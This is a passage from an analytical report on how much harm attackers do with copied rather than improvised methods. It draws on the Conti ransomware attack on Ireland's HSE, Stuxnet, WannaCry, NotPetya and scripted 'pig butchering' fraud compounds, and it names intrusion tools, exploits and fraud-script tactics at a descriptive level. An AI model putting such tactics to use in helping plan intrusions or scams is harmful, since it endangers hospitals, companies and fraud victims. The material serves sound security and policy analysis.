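| 12 May | Another hospital told the HSE that an attack seemed to be coming from the HSE's network | The HSE looked into it and concluded that the hospital was the threat |
| 13 May | The HSE's supplier reported threats on at least 16 systems that nobody had dealt with | The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart servers |

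At about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May, the attacker ran the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals. Just under two hours later, hospitals began to report that their systems were not working. The HSE soon switched off all its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet.

The attack failed at two other organisations. One was the hospital that had warned the HSE. The state auditor identifies this hospital as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. It reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall and used security software it already had. The other was the Department of Health, whose monitoring company raised the alarm on 13 May. The department brought in specialists, who installed software that blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of its systems.

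This is close to a natural experiment, because the same attacker targeted all these organisations in the same week. PwC thinks the HSE could probably have prevented most of the encryption if it had responded as the other two did. The comparison has limits, since the HSE was much larger and had a more complex network. It also had serious gaps in 25 of the 28 controls that PwC considers most effective against this kind of attack, and only about 15 full-time cybersecurity posts.

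### Damage and recovery

The investigators found evidence of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, which is probably an underestimate. The HSE's managers estimated that 80 per cent of its computer systems were damaged. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. Five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment for days, and 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services, according to the technology news site The Stack.

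The attackers demanded almost $20 million. The HSE did not reply or pay. On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a tool that would decrypt the files. The HSE's security contractor checked it and built a new version. Even so, the HSE took until 21 September to recover all its servers and all but 12 of its 1,087 applications. PwC could not tell how long this would have taken without the tool, or how much data the HSE would have lost for good.

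The best source on the cost is *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a chapter of the annual report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021 and about €4.4 million more in 2022, mostly on new office software. These figures exclude the voluntary hospitals, which are separate legal bodies, and the time of the HSE's own staff. Nobody has put a figure on the harm to patients. That would be hard to do, because hospitals were also cancelling many appointments due to Covid-19 in the same months.

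Some published figures are much larger. The HSE estimated that it would need almost €657 million over seven years for better security, and Krebs on Security (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, puts the cost of the attack at more than $600 million. A total that high makes sense only if it includes future spending on security, much of which the HSE needed even without the attack. Its internal auditors had already found outdated software in 2018 and 2019.

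The two organisations that stopped the attack spent far less. The Department of Health's direct costs, including emergency monitoring and advice, came to about €975,000, and Beaumont estimated its extra costs at €512,000. Before the attack, the department had sought bids for a monitoring service that cost €61,000 for three years.

### Which steps were copied

The record is good enough to label most stages of the attack, though some labels are guesses.

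| Stage | What the record shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Five emails to the same person with the same subject line | Copied |
| Keeping access | A way to survive a restart | Probably copied |
| Waiting | Five quiet weeks, for no recorded reason | Unknown |
| Exploring the network and taking over accounts | Common tools, used on the accounts this network happened to have | Adjusted |
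| Spreading to hospitals | Use of the trusted links between the HSE's network and theirs | Adjusted |
| Getting into Beaumont | Many failed logins, then probably a known vulnerability | Adjusted |
| Choosing files to steal | Browsing through folders and copying some of the contents | Adjusted |
| Running the ransomware | Conti's own software | Copied |
| Demanding money | Ransom notes, with samples of stolen data as proof | Probably copied |
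| Giving away the key | No recorded reason | Unknown |

The attack on Beaumont comes closest to improvisation. The attacker tried to log in, failed many times and switched to another method. The second method was probably an exploit for a flaw that had been public for some time and had a patch, so the attacker probably didn't work it out on the spot. The published review blacks out the flaw's name but gives its severity as ten out of ten. The leaked manual contained instructions for exploiting Zerologon, a flaw with the same score. If the attacker used Zerologon, the decision to switch methods may also have come from the manual. But other flaws have that score too, and PwC does not connect any step of the attack with the manual.

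The attacker also may not have had the manual. Cobalt Strike was central to both the manual and the attack, but many ransomware groups use it. The attack happened three months before the leak, and the leaked version may have been newer than any the attacker could have read.

Some improvisation could be missing from the record. The HSE did not keep central logs, and the ransomware destroyed the server that collected its antivirus alerts, so investigators had to reconstruct events from traces on individual computers. These traces can show that a tool ran, but rarely whether the person running it was following instructions or working out what to do. During the five quiet weeks, one attacker could have been handing over to the other, they could have been busy with other victims, or somebody could have spent a month solving a problem.

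The overall judgement seems safer than any single label. PwC concluded that the attacker used "relatively well-known techniques and software" and succeeded "with relative ease". Collier and Clayton point out that victims, police forces and security companies all have reasons to call an attack sophisticated. For example, when hackers stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company spoke of very smart criminals and ever more sophisticated attacks. The culprits included teenagers, who used a method known since before they were born. PwC's finding is more believable because the HSE's board paid for the review, and the opposite finding would have excused the board. But PwC sells security advice, so it had its own reason to stress weak defences.

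The two organisations that seriously obstructed the attacker escaped most of the damage. There is no sign that the attacker got round either set of defences, although there were only hours to try. Known methods and some sensible choices between them were enough against the HSE itself. A more capable attacker might have done more harm. PwC mentions attacks on medical devices, mass destruction of data, and self-spreading malware. Some of these would have taken more skill, but others would mainly have required a different aim, since a group that wants a ransom has little reason to destroy the data it is holding.

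### When the manual was not enough

Chats leaked in 2022 show the organisation that supported Conti's affiliates. According to Krebs on Security, it was structured like a small or medium-sized company, with programmers, testers who checked the malware against security products, server administrators, specialists who looked for weaknesses in other people's software, and hackers who broke into companies. In July 2021 a manager counted 62 employees, and less than two weeks later the payroll had grown to 87. Most earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month. They worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts, so that somebody was always available to fix technical problems in the network of infected computers or answer victims who wanted to negotiate.

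The hackers worked in teams under senior members, and Talos found references to team leaders and group chats in the manual. An affiliate who got stuck therefore had people to ask, but it is less clear how often affiliates did so. Krebs on Security does not quote an exchange in which a hacker runs out of instructions and a colleague helps him complete the attack, and the round-the-clock shifts served other purposes.

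Even occasional help could make a large difference. In the earlier example of an eight-step offence with a 30 per cent chance of a surprise at each step, an offender who could not improvise finished only about 6 per cent of attempts. If a skilled colleague could resolve four out of five surprises, each step would have only a 6 per cent chance of ending the attempt, and the offender would finish about 61 per cent of the time (0.94 to the power of 8).

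A hundred attacks of this kind would produce at most 240 questions. If each took an hour, one expert colleague could answer them all in six working weeks. The numbers are invented, and the model generously assumes that the expert can see the problem and answer before the defenders react. But it shows how a group can depend on improvisation even if most of its members rarely improvise.

Experts can also help in advance by writing tools that others reuse. In October 2020 one of Conti's most senior members, who called himself Professor, read a security company's analysis of attacks by Ryuk, a closely related ransomware group, and recognised one of the scripts as his own. Other people had been running it against their own victims, apparently without his knowledge.

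Conti even had a routine for dealing with antivirus updates. Microsoft updated the antivirus software built into Windows about every four hours, and any update might enable it to recognise Conti's malware. Testers therefore rechecked the malware after each update and, if the antivirus caught it, sent it back to a colleague for further disguise. This made routine work of updates that would have surprised an affiliate working alone. "Our work is generally not difficult, but monotonous," the man in charge of disguising the malware told a new recruit.

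Conti still failed often, but many of the failures recorded in the chats were administrative. Several times a week, staff begged for money to pay for servers, subscriptions and web addresses. Through simple oversights, the group repeatedly lost control of infected computers, each a possible source of ransom. Once, somebody forgot to renew a web address the group used to control them.

Two leaks in 2025 show that affiliates' skill varied widely at two other ransomware groups, Black Basta and LockBit. The first consisted of Black Basta's internal chats, and the second was data from the panel, or control website, that LockBit's affiliates used to run their attacks. Talos had similarly thought that Conti involved people of every skill level.

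A group could have such a wide range of skill because tools and colleagues make up for what individuals lack. But it might also accept weak affiliates because they cost it little, while a few strong ones bring in most of the money. If the weak affiliates succeeded regularly, instructions and tools were enough to do serious harm, but if they mostly failed, the harm still depended on people who could cope with the unexpected. To find out which is true, researchers would have to compare each affiliate's skill with the losses of that affiliate's victims, and count failed attacks too.

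A few groups carry out a large share of ransomware attacks, though counts of attacks don't show how much of the harm came from routine methods. *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups* (Whelan, Bright and colleagues, 2025) covers 865 attacks on organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022. Three groups (Conti, LockBit and Pysa) carried out 37 per cent of them, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's summary, *New AIC research examines the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups*. The average group in the study lasted 1.36 years.

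Because so few groups carry out so many attacks, a good tool or a clear set of instructions can affect hundreds of victims. The groups are short-lived, but their methods can outlast them. Professor found Ryuk's methods nearly identical to Conti's, and security experts have long suspected that Conti was largely Ryuk under a new name.

### How much of the work is maintenance

Cybercriminals outside Conti also complained about monotonous work. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied people who run services that other offenders rent. They held eleven interview sessions with operators of "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee. They also searched more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums, and chat channels where such services deal with their customers.

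The operators told interviewers that they spent most of their time on tedious maintenance. They kept servers running, dealt with complaints and replaced accounts that payment companies had closed. The work earned them little respect from other hackers, who admire technical skill, and many operators burned out. Collier and colleagues note that the work stayed mostly manual because the operators did not know how to automate it.

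Booter services are simpler than ransomware, and the people who agreed to talk may have been unusually fed up. But the Conti chats show the same pattern in a ransomware group, including the exhaustion and high staff turnover.

However, dull work sometimes involves unskilled improvisation rather than copying. Many of these operators did not understand their own systems well. When something broke, they tried one thing after another until it worked, often without learning why. They then passed on whatever had worked as rules of thumb, which other operators could copy.

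Collier and colleagues found that operators were most creative when others were working against them. Police forces, hosting companies and payment firms repeatedly shut down parts of the operators' services, and the operators found ways to carry on. They had days or weeks to experiment and could fail many times. An affiliate who runs into an alert security team halfway through an attack has much less time and may get only one attempt.

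## Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. After their release they can do only what their makers built in, whereas a ransomware affiliate who runs into trouble can ask a colleague or try something else. Three worms show how much damage is possible without improvisation. Stuxnet broke machinery at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably in late 2009 or early 2010. WannaCry and NotPetya disabled computers around the world within seven weeks of each other in 2017.

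Worms also make it easy to tell invention from improvisation, because invention happens before the release and improvisation would have to happen after it. The makers can test and rework a worm for as long as they like before releasing it, but afterwards the worm can't work out a response to something unexpected. It may contain fallbacks, such as a second way of spreading, but somebody wrote those in advance.

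### A program written for one plant

The plant at Natanz used centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at great speed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, concluded that Stuxnet was meant to change the code on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and to hide the changes from the operators. Stuxnet contained several zero-days and the first known rootkit (software that conceals other software) for such controllers. Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the American and Israeli governments, though neither has admitted making it.

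Stuxnet did nothing to the machinery at almost every site it infected. It searched for motor-speed controllers made by either of two companies, one in Finland and one in Tehran, and checked whether they ran for long periods at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, according to Softpedia's *Stuxnet Possibly Responsible for 1,000 Broken Centrifuges at Natanz*. Few machines other than uranium centrifuges run that fast. Writing this part of Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz.

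The work took years. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. That version used a different method, secretly closing valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant. This would have affected around 984 of the section's 2,952 or so centrifuges. The Institute thinks the attack could have damaged many machines without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious.

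Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes this early version spreading only inside project files for the engineering software that programs the controllers. It travelled when somebody shared a file or plugged in a removable drive. The makers later added other ways of spreading, including a zero-day that worked through removable drives. A Symantec researcher told SC Magazine that being able to adapt the program this way implied huge resources and plenty of time.

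Stuxnet's makers may have had no direct access to Natanz, so they started with organisations connected to it. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that Stuxnet recorded the time and some details of the computer at each infection, which let Symantec trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* adds that all of these infections began on ten computers. One computer apparently caught one version in June 2009 and a different one in April 2010.

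By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Stuxnet's makers wanted to reach one plant, so nearly all of these infections were useless to them.

### How far Stuxnet delayed Iran

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), in which Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security relied on international inspectors' quarterly reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and by February 2010 it had disconnected about 1,000 of them, roughly one in nine.

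Albright and colleagues inferred this from the number of centrifuges Iran removed, and presented it as preliminary. The Iranian model often broke down anyway, but the group considered Stuxnet a possible explanation because so many centrifuges had failed within a short time.

It is harder to say how much this delayed Iran, which quickly replaced the broken machines. It had fewer centrifuges installed in November 2010 than a year before, but the number running had risen from just under 4,000 to about 4,800, according to Oneindia's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 Iranian nuke fuel centrifuges a year ago* (2011). A follow-up by the Institute, which the Iran Times quotes, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Institute took the limited damage as a sign that destroying centrifuges by computer may be harder than commonly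 thought.

The same follow-up gave a reason to take the loss more seriously. Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, and it had already deployed 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns. With another 1,000 lost, it could have built only 1,000 to 4,000 more. The Institute called the effect "significant", as Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports.

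The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that the plant got more enriched uranium from a given amount of raw material after the attack, and that by October 2011 this yield was back to about its summer 2009 level. That gives little support to the belief, held by many security experts in early 2011, that Stuxnet was still making the plant less efficient. Overall, the evidence suggests that Stuxnet delayed the plant's growth for some months and had little effect on the stockpile, though nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without it.

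### EternalBlue and WannaCry

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), so their makers did not have to find a flaw themselves. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable computer remotely, without a password. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools in 2016 and released EternalBlue in April 2017.

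By then Microsoft had issued a fix. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that the NSA had worked with Microsoft to warn people. But perhaps hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked the fix when the exploit became public. EternalBlue had been a zero-day while the NSA held it, but by the time WannaCry appeared, it was an exploit for a known flaw, like those that mass attackers reuse for years.

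WannaCry was ransomware that spread between computers by itself. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group, lists it as a North Korean operation.

A worm like this has little need to cope with obstacles, because it can fail on most computers and still spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected computer attacks 100 others and the exploit works on 5 per cent of them. Each computer then infects five more, and the seventh round alone adds about 78,000 computers (5 to the power of 7, ignoring repeat infections). If owners patched so many computers that the exploit worked on fewer than 1 per cent, each infected computer would infect less than one other on average, and the outbreak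 would die out.

The auditor's investigation covers the health service in England, which the attackers had not specifically targeted. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

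Existing defences would have been enough for all the victims. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had issued critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the fix. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available, rather than Windows XP, the old, unsupported system that many people blamed. Even without the fix, better firewall management would have protected organisations. Amyas Morse, the head of the audit office, called WannaCry a "relatively unsophisticated attack" (Think Digital Partners, 2017).

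WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address before locking a computer, and if it got an answer, it did no harm. The address did not exist until Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered it that evening, which stopped the attack. WannaCry's makers had apparently not planned for this, and The Independent says Hutchins did so "accidentally". Of the 34 trusts that lost access to devices, 29 were in two regions that health officials believe the worm had reached early in the day. Another 21 trusts later turned out to have been contacting the address without losing access to anything. Some may have caught WannaCry after Hutchins made it harmless, and others may have been contacting the address as part of their security work.

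A person directing the attack could have noticed the problem and released a version without the check, but WannaCry itself could only keep checking the same address and shut down if it got a response.

### NotPetya

NotPetya began to spread on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware and displayed a demand for $300, but its makers wanted to destroy data and had kept no record of the keys that would unlock the files, so paying was pointless. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

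Much of NotPetya came from other people. The NSA developed EternalBlue. Benjamin Delpy, a French researcher, wrote Mimikatz, which reads passwords from a computer's memory, and published it for anyone to use. The part that locked the computer was a modified version of Petya, a criminal ransomware program from 2016.

NotPetya could also reach computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix. It could infect one unpatched machine with EternalBlue, collect the passwords there with Mimikatz, and use them to log in to patched machines. Its makers had written both methods into it beforehand, so it was not adapting to an obstacle, though it can look that way.

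The worm first spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The attackers had taken over its update server, so the worm arrived on customers' computers as an ordinary update. According to Greenberg, the worm shut down 22 banks, six power companies, four hospitals in Kyiv and cash machines across the country.

NotPetya then spread to companies in more than 60 other countries. As far as Greenberg could find out, Maersk, the world's largest shipping company, had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Odesa office. Within hours the worm had disabled the company's network worldwide, and lorries queued for miles outside 17 of its port terminals. The worm also destroyed every connected copy of the directory of users and permissions that the network depended on. One copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it. Staff flew it to England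 and used it to rebuild the network. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

NotPetya's makers probably did not intend all of this damage. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that NotPetya used EternalBlue only on addresses inside an organisation's own network, whereas WannaCry also used it across the internet. That would be an odd restriction in a program meant to hit the whole world. ESET traced the infections abroad to private network connections between M.E.Doc's users and their foreign partners. Russian companies suffered too, including the state oil company Rosneft. Rhysider had heard from several people that the makers told Maersk they had not expected the program to spread so far, but this is hearsay. The makers may also have seen the risk and accepted it, since it was well known that foreign companies had offices in Ukraine.

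### The 10-billion-dollar estimate

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. According to *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a survey of loss estimates for 24 large cyber incidents, this figure came from the White House and became standard partly because popular articles kept repeating it. Johansmeyer still thinks it is the most credible figure available. The alternatives include $8 billion, Johansmeyer's own off-the-cuff suggestion at a conference, and a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from the research organisation RAND, which Johansmeyer discards as extreme.

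Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, added up the losses of NotPetya's named victims and got about $4.9 billion. Even that may be too high. The total includes about $1.7 billion for the pharmaceutical company Merck, based on its insurance, and $1 billion for the delivery company FedEx. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) puts those losses at $670 million and $400 million, based on company filings and press reports. Using those figures lowers the total to about $3.3 billion.

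Indirect losses could make up the difference. Crosignani and colleagues studied eight companies that NotPetya had hit. They compared those companies' customers with similar firms elsewhere and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the eight companies lost. So $10 billion may be about right if it includes losses by the victims' customers. If it covers only direct losses, it could be two or three times too high, unless victims who published no figures lost a great deal.

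The figure for Ukraine is even less reliable. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces the usual $560 million to a remark by the finance minister, whose highest guess was a loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP. ESET found that about three quarters of infections were in Ukraine, yet even this high estimate is only about 6 per cent of the $10 billion total. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because foreign companies were larger and those with shareholders had to publish their losses. But most of the measurable cost seems to have fallen outside Ukraine, the attackers' target.

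### What the makers had not planned for

| | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invented the main methods | Mostly its makers, as far as anyone knows | The NSA | The NSA, Delpy and the criminals behind Petya |
| Who assembled the program | Probably American and Israeli agencies | North Korean hackers | Russian military intelligence |
| What went differently from the plan | It spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran | Hutchins registered the web address | Company networks carried it abroad |
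| Effect on the harm | Little, because it checked for particular equipment | Much less harm | Probably much more harm |

NotPetya's inability to respond to an unplanned situation probably made its damage worse. A human operator who wanted to hurt only Ukraine might have stopped at Maersk's office in Odesa, but the program couldn't detect that it had spread beyond its target. People who say that an AI system becomes dangerous once it can handle the unexpected usually assume that an attacker who can't do so will do less harm, which fits WannaCry but not NotPetya. How much a lack of judgement limits harm depends partly on whether the attacker cares who gets hurt.

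Stuxnet's makers cared what stray copies did, or at least wanted to stay hidden, so they made the program check what equipment it had reached. This took several years and knowledge of one plant. Iran still began to contain Stuxnet in August 2010, and the program could not respond. When the makers wanted a different method, they had to write and release a new version.

### Inventors and copyists

WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage while following fixed instructions, which suggests that an attack can do great harm without being able to adapt to new situations while it is under way. The cases can also be read as showing that such harm depends on rare inventors, because copyists rely on methods those inventors devised earlier.

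Stuxnet is the best evidence for the second reading. Nobody could have copied an earlier attack on those centrifuges, because there wasn't one. EternalBlue also supports this reading. Crosignani and colleagues say that NotPetya depended on this one exploit to spread so easily, and other people obtained the exploit only because it leaked from a powerful intelligence agency.

But many attacks can use the same invention, even without the inventor's consent. Two governments hostile to the United States used EternalBlue within three months of the leak. Inventors also aren't always rare specialists in secret agencies. Delpy worked on his password-stealing tool in public, and stolen passwords would have let NotPetya spread through many networks without EternalBlue, though perhaps less widely.

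Some of the costliest worms needed no rare exploit. The two largest losses in Johansmeyer's survey are $38 billion for MyDoom in 2004 and $37 billion for SoBig in 2003, and both worms spread mainly through email attachments that people opened. These estimates are very rough, and Johansmeyer chose them partly because they agreed with figures from Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of scaremongering. But if they are close to right, attackers who copy others have been able to do a lot of damage with fairly ordinary methods.

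The two readings are compatible. Inventors decide which methods exist, but people who can't invent may still do great harm with methods that have leaked or become public. How much harm they can do depends less on how rare inventors are than on how long a leaked method keeps working. EternalBlue still worked on a vast number of computers two months after Microsoft released a fix.

### The months inside M.E.Doc

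NotPetya is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks, because its operators did a lot of skilled work before the release. They broke into M.E.Doc's maker, a small family business in Kyiv, to get the worm onto computers across Ukraine.

ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) describes a hidden entrance that the attackers had added to a genuine part of the accounting program. ESET thought they were very unlikely to have done this without the program's source code, which developers normally keep private. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* points out that the attackers had therefore probably stolen the code first.

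At least three updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, contained the backdoor, according to SecurityWeek. Several updates in between were clean. The attackers also used the backdoor in May to spread different ransomware, perhaps as a rehearsal. They therefore kept their access for at least ten weeks while the company continued to change its product.

Nobody has published how the attackers first got in, or what went wrong along the way. The clean updates might mean that the company's developers kept unknowingly overwriting the attackers' changes, and that someone had to restore them. They might equally mean that the attackers added the backdoor only when they wanted it. Improvisation matters most in long intrusions like this one, into a company that the attackers could not easily swap for another, so it would be surprising if they had needed none.

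The dates also weaken the case that NotPetya depended on the NSA's inventors. The first tampered M.E.Doc update came out in the same month as the EternalBlue leak, and the operators presumably stole the source code earlier. They had probably started working on M.E.Doc before the exploit was public, so they may well have attacked Ukraine with some other program without the leak.

The first reading therefore holds for what NotPetya did after 27 June, but not for the operation as a whole. Almost all the damage, in Ukraine and abroad, began with computers that had received the tampered update. WannaCry is a better example of great harm done with little skill once EternalBlue existed, since there is no sign that its makers prepared a comparable break-in. Johansmeyer puts its cost at $4 billion, using an estimate from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk. It might have cost much more if Hutchins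 had not registered the web address on the first evening.

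## Scripted investment and romance fraud

Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia give most of the work in long confidence frauds to people who need no experience of fraud, many of them victims of trafficking, and have them work from scripts. They do this even though the job seems to require improvisation. Unlike a worm, which meets the same few kinds of computer again and again, a fraudster who spends weeks persuading a stranger to invest has to answer whatever that person asks.

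Fraudsters befriend or court a stranger online, then suggest investing in cryptocurrency through a website they control. The common English name for the crime, "pig butchering", translates a Chinese term that compares victims to pigs fattened for slaughter. Some researchers find the name degrading and say "romance baiting" instead.

### Inside the compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of the work. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, smuggler or money launderer. The researchers also identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

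Some of these compounds are purpose-built, with offices and dormitories, while others are converted casinos or blocks of flats. Each compound's managers provide several "investment companies" with food, lodging and protection from the local authorities. The companies have HR departments and formal training, but they threaten violence against workers who miss their quotas. They also keep these workers in debt through inflated charges, such as a bill one insider described for "breathing seaside air".

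A man forced to work in a scam compound in Laos leaked documents to the journalist Andy Greenberg, according to WBUR's *How a whistleblower risked his life to reveal the inner workings* (2026). Greenberg, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Secrets of a Scam Compound*, says the man learned to make fake profiles, received scripts, and sent hundreds of opening messages by hand every night.

The fraud has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of people, often with a text that appears to be meant for someone else, and drop those who look unpromising. They then message the others for weeks or months to build trust, posing as someone attractive and self-made who knows about investing. Finally, the victim deposits money, sees invented profits and can often withdraw a small sum. The fraudsters then press for much larger deposits. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering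 Scams*, collected 2,570 accounts from public abuse reports and describe the same slow building of trust.

In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13 per cent took money from victims, managed the operation, laundered money or handled technology. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87 per cent as the share of the labour that software could readily take over. But the figure comes from a single division, and it measures how many people do these jobs rather than how closely they follow a script.

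### What victims report losing

Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. The FBI says groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour commit most of this fraud. Reported losses to all investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $6.6 billion in 2024 and $8.6 billion in 2025.

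Investment fraud made up 7 per cent of the complaints in 2025 but 41 per cent of the losses. Phishing and spoofing, in which fraudsters pose as a real company to get passwords or financial details, are quicker and take less work, but the average complaint involved about $1,100, compared with about $118,500 for investment fraud.

These figures leave out people who never complain, including those who don't yet know they are victims. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them had not realised they were victims. The FBI also assigns each complaint to a single type of crime, so a romance that ended in a fake investment might count towards the $929 million for confidence and romance fraud instead. The figures are also mostly American, since complaints from abroad account for less than $1.6 billion of the $20.9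 billion total.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, about 7.1 times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for losses involving cryptocurrency ($80.7 billion) and AI ($6.3 billion) are also about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single number. That would be right only if victims reported every kind of loss equally often, which is unlikely. Losses to these frauds are probably well above $7.2 billion, but nobody knows by how much.

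### Where the script ends

A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that workers "just had to copy and paste" the dialogue they were given. But the survivor also described extensive training in giving victims "emotional value" and in using a personality test. The playbooks contain answers to common objections, so a worker who picks the answer that suits a particular victim is adjusting a known method.

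Good planning prevents many awkward questions. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask for details about that work. If a victim wants a video call, the company uses face-swapping software or a stand-in.

Victims will still ask some questions that the playbook doesn't cover. The worker may then have time to ask a colleague, because nobody expects an instant reply to a text message. The worker can also give up on the victim, and persistent doubts are one of the standard reasons for doing so.

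The interviews are better evidence of who handles difficult conversations than of how often they arise. To measure how often workers leave the script, researchers would have to compare complete chat logs with the playbooks. Workers' memories are a poor substitute for the logs, particularly when the workers were forced into crime and may prefer to remember that they only copied and pasted.

Senior specialists take over at the money stage. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that the companies trust only their most skilled people with it, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. The researchers think this stage requires improvisation, since the specialist must read the victim's emotions and respond to resistance. The specialist in the compounds takes over at a fixed point even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas affiliates of the Conti ransomware group could ask for help when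 they got stuck.

Most of the people interviewed were low-level workers, who probably had little direct knowledge of the money stage. Parts of that stage are also routine. For example, when victims try to withdraw their money, the fraudsters invent fees, taxes or system errors. The labels below are therefore least certain for the specialists.

| Step | Who does it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scripts and personas | Managers and team leaders | Invention at first, then mostly adjusted |
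| Making the fake investment site | An outside seller or the company's own technical staff | Copied if bought ready-made |
| Sending the first messages | Low-level workers | Copied |
| Deciding whom to pursue | The worker's team, from answers to set questions | Adjusted |
| Building trust | Low-level workers | Copied and adjusted |
| Getting through a video call | A stand-in, or a worker with face-swapping software | Copied |
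| Overcoming resistance to a large payment | Senior specialists | Adjusted, sometimes improvised |
| Refusing a withdrawal | Senior specialists | Mostly copied |

Managers and team leaders also refine the scripts. If a specialist finds a good answer to a new objection, the company can add it to the playbook for every worker to copy.

Banks and police create obstacles that the fraudster may not expect. The FBI estimates that its warnings in 2025 saved victims about $226 million. The agency stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings. It also asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases that year, and they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. Most of these cases involved other kinds of fraud or theft. Of the 642 with victims aged 60 or over, 64 concerned investment fraud.

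The FBI doesn't describe how fraudsters responded to these interventions, but they had little need to respond well, because a scam company that loses a few victims to a warning can carry on with the rest. The bureau warned 3,780 people in a year when it received almost 73,000 complaints about investment fraud.

Fraudsters also have a script for victims who have discovered the fraud. In a recovery scam, they offer to get the lost money back for a fee. Security Point Break reports that recovery scams involving cryptocurrency cost victims $1.4 billion in 2025.

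### Why a fraudster might want to be disbelieved

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2012), looks at a much older fraud and works out mathematically when fraudsters make more money by leaving people alone. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* describes the usual version as an email from a supposed lawyer who needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, promises a generous share, and then asks for advance payments. In one online collection of these emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent other West African countries.

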